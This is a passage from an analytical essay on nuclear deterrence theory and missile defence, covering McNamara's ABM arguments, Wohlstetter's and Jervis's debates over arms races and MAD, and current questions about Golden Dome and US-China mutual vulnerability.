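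McNamara was more favourable to a light ABM system costing about $4 billion. It might cut American deaths in a Chinese attack from 5 million to none if China had 25 long-range missiles in the 1970s, and from 10 million to 1 million if China had 75. It could also protect Minuteman silos, raising the number of missiles that would survive an unusually severe Soviet threat in 1974 from 90 to 280. Defending silos, unlike defending cities, leaves mutual vulnerability intact. He recommended the light system, advised against defending cities from a Soviet attack, and asked for authority to open talks with Moscow on limiting ABM systems.

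### Action and reaction

In June 1967 McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive describes Kosygin as bemused. McNamara made the argument publicly in San Francisco that September. He said that each side's actions, or even its "realistically potential actions", triggered reactions by the other, and that "it is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race".

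Weapons take years to build, so governments prepare for what a rival might have by then. McNamara also thought planners should assume the worst plausible case. If both sides do this, each will tend to build more than it turns out to need, and the other will see the excess as a threat. In the earlier example, A's interceptors stopped 30 of B's 40 submarine missiles, so only 10 got through, and B needed 20. B could restore its deterrent with ten more missiles. If B feared the interceptors might improve, it could buy 30 or 40 more, and A would have paid for a defence that left its people as exposed as before.

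*Arms-race stability* means that neither side has a strong reason to respond to the other's forces by building more. Schelling had shown arithmetically that large, protected forces are hard to disarm, and McNamara also argued that limiting defences would remove one of the main reasons to enlarge those forces.

The United States probably provided the clearest example of the process at the time. To be sure of getting through a possible Soviet defence, it developed missiles carrying several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. McNamara's staff projected almost 7,000 American missile warheads by 1976. They had considered a severe case in which the Soviet Union had 7,200 interceptors by 1974, but the Soviet Union completed only 64 launchers around Moscow.

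McNamara ended the speech by announcing an American ABM system. According to Canada Declassified's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, he presented it as a defence against China and said an agreement with the Soviet Union was no less urgent. Soviet leaders had no guarantee that the system would stay small.

### The ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country to defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. A hundred interceptors could not protect a country from thousands of warheads, so the treaty in effect committed both sides to remaining vulnerable.

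In 1991 Kent calculated how little even a somewhat larger defence would protect. He imagined 1,000 American warheads attacking 1,000 Soviet targets defended by 200 interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of success. The interceptors would stop 140 warheads and save 14 per cent of the targets' value, or about 11 per cent if the Americans added 400 light decoys. But if the Soviets could use radar to identify which warheads were heading for the most valuable targets, the same interceptors would save almost a third of the value, so radars needed limits too.

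The result would be very different for a country with few weapons. If it launched 100 warheads, a defender with 200 such interceptors could fire two at each, and only about nine warheads would get through.

The treaty did not slow the growth in warheads. An interim agreement signed on the same day froze the number of missile launchers but let each missile carry more warheads. The United States had justified multiple warheads mainly as a way to get through Soviet defences, yet it kept installing them after the treaty ruled out any large defence, and the Soviet Union soon installed its own. This suggests that the two sides' reactions to each other's weapons explained only part of the competition.

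### Was there a race?

Albert Wohlstetter doubted there was an arms race at all. In a 1976 essay reprinted by Zarate and Sokolski, he tested the common belief that the Pentagon overestimated Soviet forces, overbuilt in response and so provoked the Soviet Union into building more. He collected 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that defense secretaries had given Congress between 1962 and 1972. The midpoint of the forecast range was too high in only two of the 51, and even the top of the range reached the true figure in just nine.

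American spending on strategic forces had also fallen, from $32.6 billion in 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976 after adjusting for inflation. The total explosive power of the stockpile had once been two and a half times its 1972 level. The number of offensive warheads had grown by about half since the end of the 1950s, but their average explosive power had fallen by more than three-quarters.

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two arms control specialists, replied that nobody believed the Pentagon *always* overestimated. Wohlstetter answered by quoting Stone's statement that the Pentagon "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat". Other critics accepted that the forecasts had been low but thought they had improved, because the predicted totals had come closer to the real ones. Wohlstetter pointed out that this would happen even if the forecasters learned nothing. Suppose a forecaster predicts ten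 new launchers a year while the rival builds 100. In the tenth year, the forecaster will add ten to the 900 already built and predict a total of 910. The real total will be 1,000, so the forecast will seem 91 per cent accurate. Wohlstetter calculated that the typical long-range forecast of additional Soviet missile silos was about a third of the true number.

Wohlstetter's evidence is strong against the claim that inflated forecasts of Soviet missiles kept driving American budgets up, but weaker against McNamara's argument about missile defence. He tested forecasts of missiles and bombers, whereas the United States developed multiple warheads largely out of concern about interceptors. His figures for American forces also stop in 1972, when the number of warheads was still rising. The Soviet build-up that American forecasters missed might also have been a delayed response to the American build-up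 of the early 1960s.

Michael Krepon argued in Arms Control Wonk that the United States and the Soviet Union always competed, but often on different timetables. He recalled the view of Harold Brown, a later secretary of defense, that the Soviet Union built more whether the United States was building up or slowing down.

### Jervis and the security dilemma

In his 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma", the political scientist Robert Jervis gave a more general reason to expect restraint. The *security dilemma* is that steps a country takes to make itself safer often make others less safe, so two countries that want only security may still arm against each other. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. If defending is easier and governments can tell the weapons apart, a country can protect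 itself without alarming its neighbours.

Jervis thought that secure retaliatory forces eased the security dilemma, even though no country can reliably defend its cities against nuclear weapons. He reasoned that the ability to retaliate protects a country much as a strong defence would. Both sides can have this protection at once, because one side's submarines do not endanger the other's.

Neither side then has to match the other's purchases. A country with enough missiles hidden at sea can still retaliate even if its rival buys another 500, because the rival cannot locate the hidden ones. The country has to respond only to weapons that threaten its ability to retaliate, such as interceptors.

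The argument depends on retaliatory forces staying secure and on governments being able to recognise them as retaliatory. Submarine missiles later became accurate enough to threaten silos, and attack submarines could either protect a country's own fleet or hunt its rival's missile submarines. Jervis also recognised that both superpowers had allies and interests abroad, which secure forces at home did not protect.

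### Missile defence after the treaty

The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty because President George W. Bush wanted defences against small attacks by countries such as North Korea. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia responded by abandoning START II, an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But both countries continued to reduce their deployed strategic warheads, and in 2010 they signed New START, which limited each to 1,550. The withdrawal therefore did not set off a race in numbers. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo, both meant to get around defences.

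In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much more ambitious system, now called Golden Dome, to stop missiles from major powers as well as smaller ones. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system with broadly those capabilities would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in space accounting for 60 per cent. Hussein (2026) reported that the CBO had costed an illustrative design, not the administration's own plan. The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, has put the cost of his design at $185 billion.

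Even the CBO's version of Golden Dome might not stop a major attack by a comparable power, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Its 7,800 orbiting interceptors could engage only ten targets at once, since most would be over other parts of the world at any moment, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. That is roughly $70 billion for each missile the space layer could engage simultaneously. A rival could overwhelm a larger layer by launching a few more missiles together, and if the layer's cost rose in proportion to its capacity, the cost ratio would be far worse for the defender than any in McNamara's figures. Ground-based interceptors could still try to stop the missiles that got through.

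The current plan starts more modestly. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), Guetlein said in September that the first stage, due by 2028, would use existing technology to defend against attacks by smaller states and surprise strikes on American leaders. Protecting leaders is compatible with mutual vulnerability because it helps a government survive long enough to order retaliation. A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

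Funding is less certain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported in November that the Pentagon had asked for $17.1 billion of its 2027 funding through a separate one-off bill. Senate appropriators criticised this approach and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead.

Russia and China jointly condemned Golden Dome as destabilising in May 2025, and Russia announced tests of its nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo that October. China began expanding its arsenal well before Golden Dome. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. Earlier American defences may have contributed to this expansion, since a limited defence threatens a small arsenal more than a large one.

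New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but such a promise is much weaker than a treaty with inspections. Russia and the United States both have missiles that can carry more warheads than they do now, and adding warheads would probably be faster and cheaper than building the interceptors to stop them.

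## Is mutual assured destruction a condition or a policy?

McNamara used assured destruction as a standard for deciding how many weapons to buy. Critics of MAD have often used the term to mean a plan to attack cities. Robert Jervis saw MAD as a condition in which neither side could escape devastating retaliation, whatever its government planned. If a country dropped McNamara's standard and aimed every missile at a military base, its own cities would be just as exposed to the other side's submarines.

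The acronym MAD began as an insult. In the *Book Review Roundtable* that Gavin introduced on Jervis's work, Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, traced it to 1971. Donald Brennan, an arms control specialist who favoured missile defence, used it to argue that it was mad to arrange forces so that any war would destroy both sides. Supporters of arms control replied that they were making the best of a bad situation.

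Jervis kept the acronym and answered that "MAD is a fact, not a policy." Spurgeon Keeny and Wolfgang Panofsky had made much the same argument in a 1981 article, "MAD versus NUTS". NUTS, or "nuclear utilization target selection", was their name for strategies of fighting a nuclear war by choosing targets carefully. They argued that no such strategy could stop the two populations from being each other's hostages. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a new doctrine can remove the danger, but a weaker one to Brennan, who wanted to change the fact itself by building defences. His case depended on whether defences could work.

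The American military's basic approach to general war remained to destroy as much of the enemy's striking force as possible, so its plans never matched the picture of MAD as a plan to attack only cities. In 1974 the Nixon administration also told planners to prepare options that would spare major Soviet cities, hoping that Moscow would spare American ones. According to the political scientist Scott Sagan, writing in the *Book Review Roundtable* introduced by Mahnken, officials discovered in the 1980s that the planning staff had defined "city" in such a way that an attack meant to spare the cities would have obliterated all of them.

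### Jervis's argument

Jervis set out the consequences of MAD in his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. The *nuclear revolution* is the thesis that all-out war is unwinnable when both sides have second-strike forces, and that this transforms relations between nuclear powers. Brodie had argued something similar in 1946, but Jervis applied the thesis only to rivals that could both retaliate after a first strike.

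Jervis began by noting that a country that defeated its enemy's forces could once protect its own people and impose terms. When both sides have second-strike forces, the loser can still destroy the winner's society. Paul Nitze and the strategist Colin Gray had judged victory by which side would be better placed after the war. Jervis objected that this test ignored whether the winner would regret having fought.

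If nobody can win a nuclear war, superiority matters far less than it once did. A country with twice as many warheads as its rival still cannot protect its cities, so it has as much reason to fear escalation. A crisis therefore becomes a contest in risk-taking of the kind Schelling described. Jervis thought this usually favoured the defender of the status quo, who is likely to value what is at stake more than the challenger does. The challenger also has to start the crisis, and even a small demand makes the defender worry that more will follow.

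Jervis therefore expected peace between the superpowers, few crises and a status quo that was fairly easy to maintain. Neither side would press its advantages to the limit, and political outcomes would depend little on who had more weapons. He also thought people exaggerated the stability-instability paradox. The chance that a conventional war will turn nuclear is never zero, so nuclear weapons still help deter conventional war.

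The weakest step in the argument is from "nobody can win" to "advantages do not matter". In the earlier Berlin example, a government that counted all-out war as a loss of 1,000 would accept a risk of up to 1 per cent to keep something worth 10. If attacks on enemy missiles could cut the loss to 500, it would accept up to 2 per cent. In 1969 Henry Kissinger similarly questioned whether a president's resolve would be unaffected by how much damage the Soviet Union could do. Jervis's argument requires leaders to regard both losses as simply unacceptable. Most leaders probably would, but this is a claim about psychology and does not follow from the weapons alone.

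### The countervailing strategy

Around 1980 the Carter administration adopted the *countervailing strategy*, which aimed to deny the Soviet Union victory at every level of war, from a conventional battle in Europe to a long nuclear exchange. Much of its purpose was to protect allies by giving presidents smaller nuclear options, which would be more believable than a threat of all-out war.

Jervis thought the strategy was incoherent because it applied ideas from conventional war where they no longer worked. An advantage at one level of fighting could not settle a war that either side could escalate, and at the highest level both would lose. Keeping a war controlled also required Soviet commanders who could receive messages and restrain their forces, yet American policymakers wanted to be able to attack Soviet command and communications. Some officials accepted that superiority had no military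 use but wanted it because Soviet leaders might think it mattered. Jervis noted that this argument perpetuates itself, because making it gives Soviet leaders reason to think superiority matters. He thought any fighting in Europe would carry enough risk of uncontrolled escalation to deter an attack without the options the strategy called for.

James Schlesinger, defense secretary under Nixon and Ford, had argued that if the balance was so secure that differences between the two forces hardly mattered, new American options could not upset it either. Jervis conceded in Gavin's roundtable that he had not given this problem his full attention. His best reply is probably that such options encourage unwarranted faith that leaders can control a nuclear war, and a president with that faith is more likely to start one.

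### Did the superpowers behave as Jervis expected?

*The Revolution that Failed* (Green, 2020) uses declassified documents to show that a secure retaliatory force did not satisfy the United States in the 1970s, although Jervis's argument implies that it should have. The United States bought weapons designed to destroy Soviet silos, planned for a protracted nuclear war and periodically looked for ways to protect its population. With the possible exception of the ABM Treaty, a decade of arms control talks achieved little more than very high numerical limits.

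Defenders of the theory usually blamed the arms competition on the military and hawkish politicians. Green concluded that presidents and their advisers had wanted to compete, because they could not be sure that new technology would leave their forces secure or that Soviet leaders believed in MAD. A 1975 intelligence estimate judged that the Soviets probably expected civil defence to preserve "a political and economic cadre". The status quo could also be ambiguous. If both governments think they are defending it, as they may in a dispute like the one over Berlin, Jervis's reason for expecting the challenger to back down no longer applies.

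In Mahnken's roundtable, Sagan objected that Green gave civilian leaders too much credit for controlling the war plans, as the story of the redefined cities suggests. Green replied that civilians had asked for the elaborate options, while the military preferred an all-or-nothing plan closer to what MAD would imply. Sagan also argued that some counterforce weapons had made a crisis safer. American submarine hunting pushed Soviet missile submarines back towards their own coast, which gave American bombers more warning of an attack. Green accepted the general point but noted that the submarines that most threatened the bombers never stopped patrolling.

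Sagan's most important objection was that Jervis and his allies were giving advice, and ignoring advice does not prove it wrong. Green answered that if the advice was the only rational course, something irrational must explain why leaders rejected it, and he had found little evidence for the usual explanation. Green's challenge is fair, but leaders may also have misread their situation. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, found evidence of this in the Soviet Union, where early mathematical models of nuclear war shocked the political leadership and officials then censored or manipulated later models to make the consequences look milder. American leaders had better information and still competed. Jervis thought they felt a duty, which academics did not have to share, to reduce the damage if war came.

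The predictions about peace were more accurate. The superpowers never fought each other directly, and they had no great crises from the early 1960s until Jervis wrote. Green pointed out that economic ties or the division of the world between two dominant powers might also explain the peace. Jervis replied to his critics that leaders conducted diplomacy as though all-out war would be an unimaginable disaster, whatever weapons they bought. That theory is easier to defend than the one he published in 1989, but it explains much less about arms races.

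### Can a secure force stop being secure?

Jervis also assumed that once the superpowers had secure forces, they would keep them, since neither would let the other gain a decisive advantage. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press challenged this in 2006, arguing that the United States was close to *nuclear primacy*, the ability to disarm its rivals in a first strike. They used standard equations relating a warhead's explosive power, accuracy and reliability to the strength of its target. In 2017 they argued that better accuracy and sensors were making disarming strikes easier.

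Suppose any explosion within 200 metres of a silo destroys it, and half of all warheads land that close, so each has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo. If better guidance halves the typical miss to 100 metres, the chance rises to about 94 per cent (1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94). The exponent is 4 because the destruction radius is now twice the typical miss, and the formula squares that ratio. If one missile in five malfunctions, the chance falls to 75 per cent, but four warheads would still give the attacker more than a 99 per cent chance of destroying the silo.

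Critics of the 2006 study objected that it assumed complete surprise. In a crisis, Russia or China would probably send submarines to sea and disperse mobile missiles, and accurate weapons are of little use against targets the attacker cannot find. Lieber and Press accepted in 2017 that countries with considerable resources could still protect their forces, though this would be expensive and difficult.

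Austin Long and Brendan Green found that the United States had been better at locating Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than outsiders knew. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, which made them easier to track. In Gavin's roundtable, Long cited a 1980s memorandum by a senior adviser to the Soviet defence ministry. According to the memorandum, the land-based missile force could hit 80 targets in retaliation, rising to 150 by 2000, against a calculated requirement of 200. Soviet leaders also worried that an attack might kill the only person who could order retaliation, so they developed Perimetr, a semi-automatic system that could permit a launch without further orders.

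This evidence is strong on what Soviet officials feared but weaker on whether the United States could have escaped retaliation. The memorandum's figures leave out submarines and bombers, and strikes on even 80 targets would have been catastrophic, judging by what McNamara's analysts had expected from 100 warheads. Green himself thinks the United States came close to escaping MAD but did not.

In *Variable MADness*, Long (2025) argued that the condition depends on whether both countries can afford to maintain it. The Soviet Union was falling behind in technology, and the CIA estimated that it spent 16 to 18 per cent of its economic output on defence, probably at least twice the American share. A reader of the essay objected that the Soviet Union was straining to match the United States, which is much harder than keeping enough weapons to retaliate.

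Charles Glaser, a leading defender of the theory, gave the main reason to expect that retaliating would remain easier than disarming an opponent. Destroying a society requires hitting between tens and a few hundred targets, and each superpower had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. If 200 were enough, an attacker would have had to stop 98 per cent of the other side's warheads. Glaser accepted that good enough technology could overcome this advantage, so MAD was a condition that governments had to maintain.

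Jasen Castillo, another reviewer of Green's book, thought the United States might have escaped assured destruction but would still have suffered terribly from retaliation. He also thought this situation could make a crisis more dangerous than assured destruction would, because a first strike that reduced the damage would again be tempting.

### The United States and China

The United States would never have had to destroy close to 10,000 warheads to disarm China. Milne modelled an American nuclear attack on the forces China was likely to have in 2018. Unlike Lieber and Press, she assumed that a crisis had already led China to disperse its missiles.

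Mobile missiles were the hardest targets. A launcher travelling at 45 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10.5 kilometres of its last known position when an American missile arrived 14 minutes later. At the average road density Milne used, that circle contains about 59 kilometres of road. Covering such an area took 10 to 30 warheads, depending on their explosive power. If the last sighting was already 14 minutes old at launch, the circle would be twice as wide and contain four times as much road.

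In Milne's analysis, an attack with 363 warheads from four submarines left China at least 40 warheads that could reach the continental United States. Adding three submarines, for a total of 636 warheads, reduced that number only to about 30. When Milne loaded the same seven submarines almost to capacity, with 1,056 warheads, none of China's long-range missiles survived, but about 30 decoy launchers could have offset the extra 400 or so warheads. Nearly all the medium-range missiles that threatened American allies survived every attack. When she doubled the Chinese force to about 100 mobile long-range missiles, around 20 survived even the largest attack.

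Milne's results suggest that China could already retaliate in most circumstances, but not that it could always do so. The most successful attack required the United States to use over a thousand warheads and trust its intelligence completely, since a single missed launcher might be enough to destroy an American city. However, the model left out American bombers, land-based missiles and conventional weapons.

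In 2015 Milne interviewed 24 American and Chinese experts and former officials. Most thought mutual vulnerability already existed, and most thought American leaders would tolerate damage from no more than a few warheads. Chinese participants feared that missile defences, conventional weapons or better surveillance might allow the United States to escape it. Most of the Americans thought vulnerability would last, because China could add missiles or decoys more easily than the United States could counter them.

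China's forces have since grown. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated in July 2026 that China had about 600 warheads, with more in production. That month a Chinese submarine fired what was probably a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. The JL-2 cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China, but the Pentagon believes China has replaced its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3.

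By 2021 analysts had also found more than 100 new missile silos in China. If the United States aimed four warheads at each silo, as in the earlier example, 100 more silos would require about 400 more warheads, even if some silos were empty, because the attacker could not safely ignore them. The expiry of New START has helped the United States in one respect, since the treaty would have prohibited the extra warheads in Milne's largest attack. Overall, China's ability to retaliate is probably more secure than in her model.

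Neither American nor Chinese policy fully reflects the two countries' mutual vulnerability. In 2010 the Obama administration said that strategic stability with China was as important as stability with other major powers, which implied, but did not state, that China could retaliate. According to Zhao's *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026), Washington still regards damage limitation as a rational aim and keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances, but denies that it is preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Beijing says its weapons are only for deterring nuclear threats, and takes the American interest in damage limitation as evidence of a war-fighting strategy. Zhao sees little prospect of an arms control agreement.

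American officials also still want limited options. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quoted Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as wanting "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in a conventional war between great powers. This resembles the thinking behind the countervailing strategy, and Jervis's objections to that strategy still apply.

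Supporters of acknowledging vulnerability argue that trying to escape it would waste money, push China to build more weapons and make a crisis more dangerous. Most objections concern allies and limited war. Some of Milne's American participants worried that Chinese leaders who felt safe from a disarming strike would take greater risks in a regional conflict, expecting the United States to back down rather than lose a few cities.

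Whether to officially acknowledge mutual vulnerability depends partly on what China wants. Jervis (1989), in *Le débat sur les notions de dissuasion et de sécurité*, observed that threats can restrain an expansionist government but make a frightened one more dangerous, and that governments find it very hard to tell which kind they face. Acknowledgement would do more good if Beijing mainly fears a first strike than if it is waiting for a chance to take Taiwan.

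The answer also depends on what the United States has promised to defend. In Mahnken's roundtable, Green argued that China will usually care more about its own region than the United States does, so a U.S. government that keeps its commitments there will want nuclear superiority to compensate. He thought Glaser's support for accepting MAD was connected to his support for ending the U.S. commitment to Taiwan.
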